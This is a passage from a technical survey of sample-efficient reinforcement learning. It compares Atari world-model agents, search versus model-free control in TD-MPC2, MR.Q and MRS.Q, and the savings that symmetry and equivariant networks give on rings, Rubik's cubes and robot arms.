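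*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) examines whether larger world models help. Kim trained models of different sizes on 100,000 recorded steps per game. With a separate model for each game, larger models predicted better in 12 games and worse in six. Size made little difference in six more, and in the last two, prediction got worse and then improved as size increased. Size had a more predictable effect on a single model of all 26 games. Once that model was large enough to fit the training data, making it larger did not worsen prediction in any game. At a given size, however, the separate models predicted better.

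Kim also trained policies entirely inside the best separate models and reports a median score of 0.770, where 1 is the level of the expert agents that produced the recordings, not human level. Those agents had played for hundreds of millions of steps. The result shows that a world model can recover much of a skilled player's ability from recordings, but it provides little evidence about how fast an agent learns from its own play.

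### The best scores in late 2026

Two model-free agents from 2026 build on the idea of averaging several value networks. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five copies of BBF into MeanQ-BBF. Its IQM was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF and 0.72 for one network enlarged to about the size of all five combined. All three made only two updates per action to save computation, and none reached the full BBF's 1.045. MeanQ-BBF took eight times as much computation as the single BBF.

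The agent by Chen and colleagues combines an ensemble with a rule against one kind of overestimation. When an action earns a reward, the network tends to raise its estimate for the same action in the next state, which looks similar. The Q-learning update then feeds that raised estimate back into the estimate for the first state. The rule excludes the rewarded action when the update picks the best next action. This agent scored slightly higher than BBF on IQM (1.070 to 1.045) and more clearly so on the median, but its mean was lower.

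| Agent | Use of a world model | Mean | Median | GPU-hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Imagined practice | 33% | 13% | – |
| Retuned Rainbow | None | 35% | 19% | – |
| IRIS | Imagined practice | 105% | 29% | 84 or 168 |
| STORM | Imagined practice | 127% | 58% | 7 |
| DIAMOND | Imagined practice | 146% | 37% | 98 |
| Simulus | Imagined practice | 165% | 98% | – |
| EfficientZero | Search | 195% | 109% | 34 |
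| EfficientZero V2 | Search | 243% | 129% | – |
| BBF | None | 225% | 92% | 5 |
| Ensemble by Chen and colleagues | None | 180% | 105% | – |

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that can also handle continuous actions, has the highest mean and median. Zhang and colleagues' table lists its mean as 243%, but the per-game scores in that table average about 268%, so its lead may be larger than the listed mean suggests. Averaging the middle half of the games gives roughly 1.26 for EfficientZero V2 and 1.08 for BBF. A world model with search therefore still gives the best result for two hours of play, but its advantage over the best model-free agents is modest. This comparison measures the difference in score and not how many steps are saved.

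### Few runs, familiar games

Small differences between these scores mean little, because most papers run each game with about five random seeds and some agents' scores vary a great deal. STORM's originally reported mean was 126.7%, but Zhang and colleagues got 114.3% with the official code and settings. That 12-point drop is larger than some of the improvements of one world model over another. On Frostbite, STORM's score fell from 1,316 to 366.

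Tuning is another problem, since researchers develop their agents on the same 26 games they report results on. Lim and colleagues, for example, tried two batch sizes for JEDI and reported the better result for each game. A user with a new game would have to train with both, so JEDI's real budget is closer to 200,000 steps than 100,000.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on the 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. These games were harder, but most of BBF's design choices helped even more on them. On both sets of games, BBF roughly matched what DQN had achieved with 500 times as much data. BBF also performed well when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

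Even so, "human level" describes an average across games. BBF beats the tester in only 12 of the 26. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore many scenes, the tester scores 69,571 and EfficientZero V2 scores 100. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that the selection also leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Besides two hours of practice with the game, the tester had a lifetime of experience with balls, ladders and enemies, while the agents started with no prior experience.

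### A ball that disappears

A high score doesn't show that an agent has a good world model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents, froze their finished world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21:

| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
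|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When Lu and colleagues had an independent player play Pong in the frozen models, they saw balls vanish, reverse direction in mid-air and bounce wrongly off the paddle. The problem extends beyond Pong. Policies from frozen models did worse than the original agents in 22 to 26 of the 26 games, depending on the model (they left out DIAMOND because of the compute it needs). They trained each original agent only once, but the gaps in Pong are far too large for that to matter much.

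One possible explanation is that the agents don't need their models to be reliable simulators. While an agent is learning, its model keeps adjusting to new data and only has to be roughly right about situations close to those the current policy encounters. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected and Simulus didn't get worse, so the explanation fits only some of the agents.

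Part of the problem is that the ball is so small. It covers about one of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, so a model can lose it completely and still have a very low average error. Lu and colleagues added a separate penalty for errors in the area around the ball. With the same recorded data, this raised the Pong scores of policies trained in four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. Scores didn't improve for STORM, because its main fault was that the paddle responded wrongly to the agent's actions. The best of the new policies still averaged −1, and the method requires someone to know beforehand that the ball matters.

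*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by having the model predict which pixels will change noticeably. Moving objects of any kind then count for more than a static background. Adding this prediction task to existing world models improved performance by 10% to 45% across several benchmarks, and by 55% in Breakout, another game that depends on following a small ball.

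## The same learned model with and without planning: TD-MPC2 and MR.Q

EfficientZero and BBF both learned to predict future latent states and reached similar scores, but only EfficientZero used its predictions to search. A world model may therefore save experience mainly because learning to predict gives the agent better features, and less because the agent can plan with it. Running the same agent and model with and without planning would test this directly. Comparing TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two similar agents for controlling simulated bodies, comes close to that test.

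### Two agents with nearly the same model

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent that searches in a latent space and never reconstructs its observations. Like EfficientZero, it has networks that predict the next latent state z and the reward, estimate values and propose actions, and it uses a consistency loss to keep the predicted latent states close to those encoded from observations.

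Before every real step, TD-MPC2 searches as follows:

1. It takes 24 action sequences from its policy, each three steps long, and draws 488 random ones centred on its previous plan.
2. It runs all 512 through the model and gives each the score r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ Q(z₃, a₃).
3. It centres the random sequences on a weighted average of the best 64 and draws them again, for six rounds in all.
4. It carries out the first action of one of the best sequences.

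This comes to about 9,200 imagined steps for each real one. Three steps cover only a fraction of a second of movement, so most of the reward comes after the plan ends, and the last term of the score has to account for it.

With the same settings on 104 tasks, TD-MPC2 did better on average than SAC, DreamerV3 and its predecessor in each of four benchmark collections. On ten tasks with camera images, it performed about as well as DreamerV3 and the model-free DrQ-v2. However, these agents differ in many ways besides search.

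*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, which is based on the hypothesis that the real benefit of a learned model is the features learned by training it. MR.Q's encoder learns by predicting latent states, rewards and the end of the episode up to five steps ahead. The policy and value networks use the resulting features but learn only from real transitions. MR.Q chooses actions with its policy, without planning.

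A simplified linear case shows why features that are good for prediction should also be good for estimating values. Suppose a row of numbers z describes a state-action pair, the reward is zw, and the description of the next pair is zW, where w and W are fixed weights. The value is then

Q = zw + γ zWw + γ² zW²w + …

which is again a weighted sum of the numbers in z. For example, let z be the single number 1, let the reward be 2z, and let z halve at every step. With γ = 0.9, the value is 2 + 0.9 + 0.405 + …, or about 3.64. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for fixed features, a model-free update settles on the same values as running the linear model forward. The error in those values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest combined error in the predicted reward and features. In this setting, then, running the model forward adds nothing that the model-free update wouldn't find from the same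 data.

The actual agent has to depart from the theory in several ways to perform well. A version of MR.Q that kept the theory's linear value estimate scored far worse on every benchmark. The theorem gives a reason to expect predictive features to help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the actual agent.

In tests on 118 environments with the same settings, MR.Q had the highest average on the DeepMind Control Suite, both from direct measurements of the body and from images. DreamerV3 did better on Atari but had 40 times as many parameters. Predictive training helped MR.Q even though it never plans. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed this training, so that the encoder learned only from errors in the value estimate, the Control Suite average fell by 0.19 with direct measurements and by 0.07 with images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human-normalized score on Atari fell by 78 percentage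 points.

### Adding search to one agent and removing it from the other

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested MR.Q with TD-MPC2's search procedure, and TD-MPC2 without search, so that it just followed its policy. Search lowered MR.Q's score on all 12 Control Suite tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 11 of them. On humanoid-stand, where the maximum is 1,000 points, search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Search also lowered each agent's score on four of five Gym tasks.

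MR.Q's error in predicting latent states over three steps was lower than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the 17 tasks, so MR.Q doesn't seem to have had the worse model. The comparison is imperfect because each agent predicts its own learned latent state, although Chang and colleagues put the two on a common scale. They also measured the difference between the score that the search gives an imagined sequence and the return the agent actually got. This error is in units of reward, and MR.Q's was lower on 11 tasks.

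Other researchers had already questioned the link between accurate prediction and good control. Lambert and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that a model is trained to predict the next step well, while the goal is a policy that performs well. The vanishing ball in Pong is an extreme case. Chang and colleagues also cite a finding by Palenicek and colleagues (2023) that even perfect models bring diminishing gains, which agrees with MBPO's mixed results when it used the simulator as its model.

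### How search can fail with a perfect model

Chang and colleagues give an example in which both the model and the values are exactly right. The states form a chain with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of the A actions moves the agent forward, and the others send it to a dead end it can never leave. Every state on the chain has a positive value because the reward is still within reach, while the dead end has a value of zero.

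Suppose the agent imagines m random sequences of n actions and adds the true value of the state in which each one ends. A sequence has a positive score only if all n actions are right, which has a probability of 1/Aⁿ. The chance that at least one of the m sequences succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability is about 0.63 for a horizon of three steps. It falls to about 0.10 for four steps and to 10⁻⁷ for ten. To reach 0.63 again at ten steps, the agent would have to simulate ten billion sequences. Improving the model can't help, because it already makes no errors. Yet an agent that compared the values of the ten possible next states would find the right action immediately.

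TD-MPC2 searches less blindly than the example does, because it takes some of its sequences from the policy and improves the others over six rounds. The example therefore doesn't predict how often TD-MPC2 will fail, but it gives a reason to keep the horizon short that is separate from compounding error. That reason can't explain the difference between the two agents, because both searched three steps ahead.

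### Why search inflates the values

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way the agent learns its values. Both agents update Q towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the policy would take in the next state. Without search, the agent acts on its policy. If Q is too high for some action, the policy comes to prefer it, the agent tries it, and the disappointing result corrects the estimate. With search, the agent often does something else. The policy may go on preferring an overrated action that the agent hardly ever takes, so no real transition corrects the error, and the update passes it back to earlier states. The search then uses the same inflated values to score the ends of its imagined sequences.

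The agent could avoid the mismatch by searching for the action used in each update target. But each update uses 256 transitions, so the searches would take about 2.4 million imagined steps per update.

Chang and colleagues measured the overestimation by returning the simulator to states from the agent's own episodes and comparing the estimated values with the returns that followed. Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimation in nearly every environment. Search harmed MR.Q's performance except on Gym's Ant, where the overestimation was lowest and the score improved. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its values were still much too high on the five tasks where it did better without search. This is only a correlation, so the better evidence comes from reducing the overestimation and seeing whether search then helps.

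Their remedy is an agent called MRS.Q, which adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value networks instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the update target and at the end of an imagined sequence. The estimates tend to be close together for actions that are common in the data and further apart for others. Suppose they range from 48 to 52 for a familiar action and from 30 to 70 for an unfamiliar one. Both might average 50, but the lowest estimates are 48 and 30, so the search ranks the familiar action higher. TD-MPC2 has five value networks, but its estimates are less conservative. It uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in its updates and their average in its search.

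### What search adds after the repair

Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on over 50 tasks, with a million real steps and ten runs per task. In the table, a Gym score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, a model-free actor-critic agent on which MR.Q builds. The other scores are average rewards divided by 1,000. BMPC extends TD-MPC2 by training the policy to imitate the search.

| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench | HumanoidBench with hands |
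|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q's clearest success is on the humanoid with hands, which has many more joints to control. On the running task, MRS.Q scores 783 out of 1,000 and MR.Q scores 44. Even the unrepaired search raised MR.Q's average on the tasks with hands from 0.31 to 0.38. MRS.Q also does better than MR.Q on the humanoid without hands, but only matches TD-MPC2. On Gym its lead over MR.Q is within the margin of error, and on the Control Suite it scores slightly lower than MR.Q. Fujimoto and colleagues had suggested that the usual benchmarks might be too simple to show a benefit from planning, and the results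 with hands fit that idea.

With two value networks instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less damage there because rewards are more frequent and episodes don't end early. Using the lowest of ten estimates also slightly raised TD-MPC2's average in all four collections, though on Gym the gain was within the margin of error.

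These tests don't fully separate search from the other changes. The ablations don't include MR.Q with ten value networks and no search, so some of the gain over MR.Q may come from better value estimates alone, as it did with REDQ. On HumanoidBench, MR.Q also held each action for two steps, while MRS.Q chose a new one at every step. The scores compare the agents at a fixed budget, not by the number of steps they need to reach a target.

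The time spent on search is easier to isolate. A million steps of Gym's HalfCheetah took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 with MR.Q using ten value networks, 45 with TD-MPC2 and 53 with MRS.Q. Most of the extra time therefore goes into search, which isn't worth it on the Control Suite but may be on a humanoid with hands.

### Two hundred tasks with one agent

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2026) extends TD-MPC2 into Newt, a single agent for 200 tasks, which include controlling robot arms and walking bodies and playing video games. Newt receives a written instruction for each task, learns first from demonstrations, and then practises all the tasks together. Hansen and colleagues report that it performed better and needed less data than a set of strong competing methods. It also adapted quickly to new tasks and could carry out a plan without observing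 the results along the way, which requires a model that stays accurate for more than a step or two.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares Newt with MR.Q after 10 million real steps, whereas earlier evaluations used 100 million or more. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks when the researchers trained the agents on one group at a time. They also trained a single agent with each method on all 200 tasks. After two million steps, MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt scored 0.08, but by then the agents had taken an average of only 10,000 steps per task, and neither was good at many of them. MR.Q's lead then narrowed to between 5% and 8%, and the two finished at about the same level.

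MR.Q's advantage in wall-clock time was more consistent. In the five groups for which the paper plots scores against hours of training, MR.Q reached high scores sooner because it doesn't have to search before each action. It also adapted better to 28 tasks held back from training. After 200,000 steps of practice on each, its average score was 0.62 and Newt's was 0.55, although Newt scored higher on 11 of the 28.

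The paper attributes MR.Q's success to its features, and some of its tests support this. Adding MR.Q's kind of predictive training to PPO improved its results on two Gym tasks at all four network sizes. PPO without this training gained little or nothing from larger networks. Another test replaced MR.Q with plain TD3, which received the raw measurements and the instruction and learned no predictive features. TD3 did worse than MR.Q in three of four groups of tasks and about as well in the fourth. In two of the groups, 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features lay along 89 and 66 independent directions, compared with 21 and 15 for TD3, which suggests that TD3 represented far fewer differences between situations.

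But TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four groups, without the predictive features or planning that Newt has. Good features therefore can't be the whole reason MR.Q beat Newt. The short training budget may be part of the reason. MR.Q stayed ahead in selected runs of up to 50 million steps, but that is at most half of what earlier evaluations used. Demonstrations should help Newt most at the start of training, but the paper's description of its training protocol doesn't mention any. A more direct test of planning would be to remove the search from Newt and train it for the same number of steps, with the demonstrations it was designed to use.

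## What a known symmetry saves on rings and Rubik's cubes

TD-MPC2, MR.Q and the other agents described so far had to learn how their environments work from their own steps or from recordings. A designer often knows part of this beforehand. For example, when a pole balanced on a moving cart falls to the left, the right response is the mirror image of the response to a fall to the right. An agent that starts with this fact should have to learn only one of the two responses.

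*Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001) defined symmetry through equivalent pairs of state and action. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) extended existing methods for shrinking decision problems to cover symmetries. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) gave formulas for how much experience symmetry saves and compared them with experiments on a ring-shaped board and on Rubik's cubes.

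### Orbits and the merged problem

In the pole task, known as CartPole, the state consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The mirror transformation g reverses the sign of all four and swaps the actions "push left" and "push right". It is a symmetry because the rules of the problem stay the same:

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

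Here gs and ga are the transformed state and action. A symmetry group G is a set of such transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of applying any two in a row. For example, the mirror and doing nothing form a group with two elements.

The orbit of a state is the set of states that the group can turn it into. Most orbits in CartPole contain a state and its mirror image. A motionless upright pole in the middle of the track is its own mirror image, so its orbit has only one member.

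Merging each orbit into a single state gives a smaller problem, called the quotient. The map from the original problem to the quotient is an MDP homomorphism. It assigns each state to a merged state and each action to an action in the quotient, and the action assignment can differ from state to state. The map must preserve the rewards and the total probability of landing in each merged state. An agent can solve the quotient and translate the actions back to the original problem.

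### Why the optimal values stay the same

Merging is safe only if equivalent states have the same optimal value. The proof improves a table of estimates step by step and shows that the symmetry survives each step:

1. Set Q(s, a) = 0 for every pair. Then Q(gs, ga) = Q(s, a), trivially.
2. Replace every estimate at once by R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′.
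3. The highest old estimate in gs equals the highest old estimate in s, because g only reorders the actions.
4. The pairs (s, a) and (gs, ga) have the same reward. Each next state s′ of the first pair matches a next state gs′ of the second, with the same probability and, by step 3, the same highest estimate. The two new estimates are therefore equal.
5. Repeating step 2 brings the estimates ever closer to the optimal values, so the optimal values have the symmetry too.

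If a is the best action in s, then ga is the best action in gs, so the optimal policy is equivariant. When the pole is upright and still, pushing left and pushing right are tied for best, and an equivariant policy has to choose each half the time. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances*, also prove equivariance for episodes of fixed length by working backward from the last step.

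### Three ways to build it in

The simplest method is to convert each state to a standard form before passing it to the agent. On a ring, a program can rotate the board until the goal is at square 0. The learning algorithm and network don't change, and the agent never receives two versions of the same state. But someone has to write a rule that picks the same version every time, and a small change in the state can lead to a very different orientation.

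Another method adds transformed copies of the data. After a real step (s, a, r, s′), the agent also learns from (gs, ga, r, gs′) for each g in the group. These extra transitions are correct, unlike a learned model's predictions, and require no additional real steps. A network trained on them still has to learn the symmetry, though, and may learn it only approximately.

The remaining method is to constrain the network so that it can represent only equivariant policies. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give a general recipe for this. If L is the effect of a transformation on a layer's input and K its effect on the output, the layer's weights W must satisfy KW = WL. Averaging over the group turns any weights into weights that do:

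S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K⁻¹ W L

Suppose a layer has one input, the pole's angle, and two outputs, the scores for pushing left and right, with weights 1 and 3. The mirror reverses the input's sign, which changes the weights to −1 and −3, and swaps the outputs, which changes them to −3 and −1. Averaging these with the original weights gives −1 and 1. With the averaged weights, a pole leaning right gets a higher score for pushing right, and a pole leaning equally far left gets the same two scores, swapped. The layer has one free weight instead of two. Stacking such layers, with suitable functions between them, makes the whole network equivariant.

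With roughly the same number of trainable weights, these networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, on a predator-and-prey grid, and over the first 15 million frames of Pong. On Pong they also beat two methods that use transformed copies. Their advantage was much smaller on Breakout.

The benefit can also fade with practice. Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (*Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) tested a constrained network on Snake, whose square board has eight rotations and reflections. After 3,000 episodes it earned 30% more reward than an ordinary network, with 90% fewer weights. On Pacman, where the maze as a whole has only a mirror symmetry, the constrained network was slightly ahead in the early episodes, but the ordinary one caught up.

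Constrained networks can also take much more computation. *Reinforcement Learning with Euclidean Data Augmentation for State-Based Continuous Control* (2024) compares both methods on a small simulated arm. The constrained network needed the fewest real steps, followed by added copies, and both clearly beat the other agents. But a million steps took more than 70 hours with the constrained network and about two hours with added copies.

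### Counting the saving once

To calculate the saving, Mazouz and colleagues start from a bound by Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. It limits the number of episodes in which an agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. Leaving out logarithms and the allowed chance of failure, the limit is

H² C |S||A| / ε²

where H is again the number of steps per episode and C is the largest number of different next states that one action can lead to. Since the merged problem is an ordinary decision problem, the same bound applies to it with smaller numbers.

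Rotating a ring of N squares turns each state into N equivalent ones but does not change the moves, because "one square clockwise" means the same everywhere. Merging the equivalent states divides the number of states by N without changing |A| or C, so the upper bound falls by a factor of N. The corresponding lower bound, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case, falls by the same factor.

Mazouz and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 100,000 states and 100,000 rotations, where the possible saving is 100,000-fold. But if rotations can turn any state into any other, all the states merge into one. The same moves then earn the same rewards from every square, and the agent has nothing to learn about where it is. A goal on a fixed square would break the symmetry. In their experiments, the goal moves and its position is part of the state.

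Their general theorem seems to overstate the saving. It divides the bound by three factors: the sizes of the orbits of the states, of the actions and of the possible next states. A simplified CartPole might have two actions and 100 states, none of which is its own mirror image. The 200 state-action pairs form 100 orbits, so the mirror symmetry saves a factor of two. The theorem's first two factors instead give 50 states and one action, or 50 pairs, which would leave the agent nothing to decide. Pushing left with the pole leaning left is equivalent to pushing right with it leaning right, but not to pushing right with it leaning left.

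An orbit of pairs can't have more than |G| members, because each member comes from applying one of the |G| transformations. If the group acts freely, meaning that only the identity (the transformation that does nothing) leaves any state unchanged, there are exactly |S||A|/|G| orbits. Actions within a single state can merge only through transformations that leave that state unchanged, as with the upright pole, and the state's own orbit is then smaller than |G| by at least the same factor. Counting states and actions separately can therefore count the same saving twice.

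Cioba and colleagues instead count the orbits of state-action pairs. They analyse Q-learning that updates every transformed copy of a pair after each real step, and replace |S||A| in its regret bound with the number of these orbits. They also note that merging states and actions independently doesn't, in general, define a smaller problem. Separate savings factors for states and actions are correct when separate symmetries produce them. For example, Pong's controls include a duplicate pair of up and down actions. Swapping the duplicates affects only the actions, so merging them adds to the saving from the mirror symmetry.

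The factor for next states is also doubtful. C falls only if two possible outcomes of the same action are equivalent to each other. C also appears in Dann and Brunskill's upper bound but not in their lower bound or in the best regret bounds in the opening section, so a smaller C may tighten that upper bound without reducing the number of episodes an agent needs.

A loose bound can also exaggerate the saving. For tables of states, both the orbit count and the lower bound support a saving of |G|. The main algorithm of Cioba and colleagues estimates values from the similarity between states, averaged over all transformed copies. Its regret bound falls by a factor of |G|, which, taken literally, would mean |G|² times fewer episodes for a table. The bound for Q-learning falls only by √|G|. The first bound has more room to fall because it grows in proportion to |S||A|, while the Q-learning bound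 grows only with the square root of |S||A|.

### The ring, from 5 squares to 40

In the ring experiment, each square apart from the goal has a 70% chance of holding a mine. The agent loses a point for hitting a mine and earns 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It moves one or two squares in either direction and has at most 4N steps. Each episode begins with new mines and a new goal.

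Both agents were DQNs with the same network and settings. Mazouz and colleagues call one of them equivariant, but its network is an ordinary one. It gets its advantage from the standard form, with the goal always at square 0. The table gives the average number of steps to convergence over ten runs:

| Squares (N) | Ordinary agent | Agent with standard form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280 | 290 | 1.0 |
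| 10 | 484 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 789 | 493 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1,966 | 829 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

If the saving matched the bound, the ratio would equal N. It is far below N up to 35 squares and about twice N at 40. Random variation between runs is large at 40 squares, but not enough to explain this.

The bound doesn't predict these agents' results. It limits the number of bad episodes, but the table reports steps, and episodes can last longer on a larger ring. The bound also applies to an algorithm that keeps separate statistics for every state and deliberately tries actions it has little data on. A DQN explores by taking random actions, and its network generalizes, so one update changes the estimates for many states.

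Generalization matters a great deal here because the mines are part of the state. There are N²·2ᴺ⁻¹ combinations of mines, goal and agent position, or 400 on the smallest ring and about 9 × 10¹⁴ on the largest. The standard form cuts the larger number to about 2 × 10¹³, and the agent still saw almost none of those states before it converged after 2,157 steps. It must have learned a rule that works across layouts, so the number of states is a poor guide to how long learning should take.

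The standard form makes that rule simpler. With the goal always at square 0, the direction and distance to it depend only on the agent's own position. The ordinary agent has to find the goal among N squares and compare two positions around a circle. On five squares, the network apparently learns to do this without extra experience. On larger rings this is harder, and the standard form can reduce the experience needed by more than a factor of N.

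This may explain why the ordinary agent falls behind, but not why it does so suddenly. Between 35 and 40 squares, its step count rises 29-fold, while the other agent's rises only 1.6-fold. The growth in the number of states can't be the reason, because that number also grows about fortyfold between 30 and 35 squares, where the ordinary agent's step count only doubles. Part of the reason might be that the goal is always worth 10 points, but the agent has to cross more mines to reach it on a larger ring. Jumping back and forth between two safe squares loses no points, so an agent that is slow to find the goal could get stuck doing that. Mazouz and colleagues didn't test this. They also used the same settings for every ring size, so a DQN tuned for 40 squares might do much better.

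They also joined three rings into a three-dimensional grid with five squares in each direction, 125 in all. The agent with the standard form finished training with an average score of 17 out of a possible 20. The ordinary agent scored −67, close to the −70 expected from landing on random squares for 100 steps without finding the goal. The network may have put the ordinary agent at a further disadvantage, because it averages its features over the grid before choosing a move. This can blur the goal's location, which does no harm if the goal is always in the same place.

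### The same cube with more stickers

For the Rubik's cubes, a network estimates how many turns a scrambled cube is from being solved, and a search uses the estimates to find a solution. The program knows exactly what each turn does, so it has no real steps to save. Mazouz and colleagues instead compare the share of test cubes solved after training.

The group consists of the 24 ways to rotate the whole cube. One version of the program replaces each cube with a standard form, the rotated copy whose list of stickers comes first in a fixed order. Another uses a constrained network built by van der Pol and colleagues' method. The table gives the averages over ten runs:

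| Cube | Ordinary network | Standard form | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 61.7% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 42.7% | 83.7% | 81.0% |

The standard form did as well as the constrained network at every size, within the margin of error. Both did far better than the ordinary network on the two largest cubes. A constrained network may therefore be unnecessary when a standard form is easy to compute.

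It is less clear that merging equivalent states produced these gains. The program can turn only the six outer faces, so on the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cubes the pieces between two corners always move together as a block. Both cubes are therefore the ordinary 3 × 3 puzzle with more stickers. All three have the same 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable arrangements, yet the ordinary network got much worse as the cube grew. The size of the input is a more likely cause than the number of states, since it rises from 324 numbers for the 3 × 3 cube to 900 for the 5 × 5.

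Turning only the outer faces also keeps the centre of every face in place. Rotating the whole cube would move the centres, so two different scrambles of a 3 × 3 cube can never be rotated copies of each other. To merge equivalent scrambles, the program would have to exchange the colours as well as rotate the cube, but the standard form is described as using only rotation. If that description is complete, the standard form merges reachable states only on the 2 × 2 cube, which has no centres. There it reduces about 88 million arrangements to 3.7 million, but the ordinary network solved every 2 × 2 cube anyway. The theorem doesn't explain the substantial gains on the larger cubes.

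### Finding the first reward

A symmetry lets an agent learn more from each result, but the agent still has to get a useful result. If an agent acts at random until it first reaches the goal, rotating its view of the board doesn't change its chance of getting there, so the first reward takes just as long on average. Until then, transformed copies of its failed attempts contain no reward either. Dyna-Q had the same problem in the maze, where imagined steps didn't help until the agent had found the goal once.

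An agent that explores deliberately can benefit earlier. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm keeps a range of models that fit the data and plans with the most favourable one, which leads it to try actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In the merged problem, trying an action once counts for all its equivalent versions, so the agent has fewer state-action pairs to investigate. The bound holds for this kind of learner, but the size of the symmetry group still limits the saving. Using all 24 rotations, with the colours exchanged to match, would still leave about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ arrangements of the 3 × 3 cube.

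Cube solvers avoid the problem by scrambling a solved cube, so their training data include many positions only a few turns from the solution. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained networks to estimate how many random turns had been made from the solved state, using 8 billion positions per network. Their search then kept up to 17 million of the most promising positions at each step. It solved 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cubes whose inner layers also turn, with 7.4 × 10⁴⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁷⁴ arrangements, without any built-in knowledge of the puzzle's structure. The method requires a known solved state and the ability to start there, and an agent that has yet to find its first reward has neither.

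## Robot arms with built-in rotational symmetry, and what happens as data grow

The symmetries of the ring and the cubes applied to lists of squares and stickers. A robot arm has to work from camera images, can move by any small amount, and takes about a second for each real step. If the camera points straight down at a block on a table and someone turns the table by 90 degrees, the movement that picks up the block turns by 90 degrees too. An agent with this fact built in doesn't have to learn to pick up blocks from each direction separately.

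### Turning the table

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, built rotational symmetry into DQN and SAC. SO(2) is the group of all rotations in a plane. The state in their tasks is a depth image seen from above and centred on the gripper, in which each pixel records a height. An action is five numbers: two for horizontal movement and one each for moving up or down, turning the gripper, and opening or closing it.

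When the scene turns, only the two numbers for horizontal movement turn with it. After a quarter turn, a move of 2 cm to the right becomes a move of 2 cm forward, while "lower the gripper by 2 cm" stays the same. Neither the physics nor a reward for lifting the block depends on which way the table faces, so the optimal values stay the same and the optimal policy is equivariant, as in the previous section.

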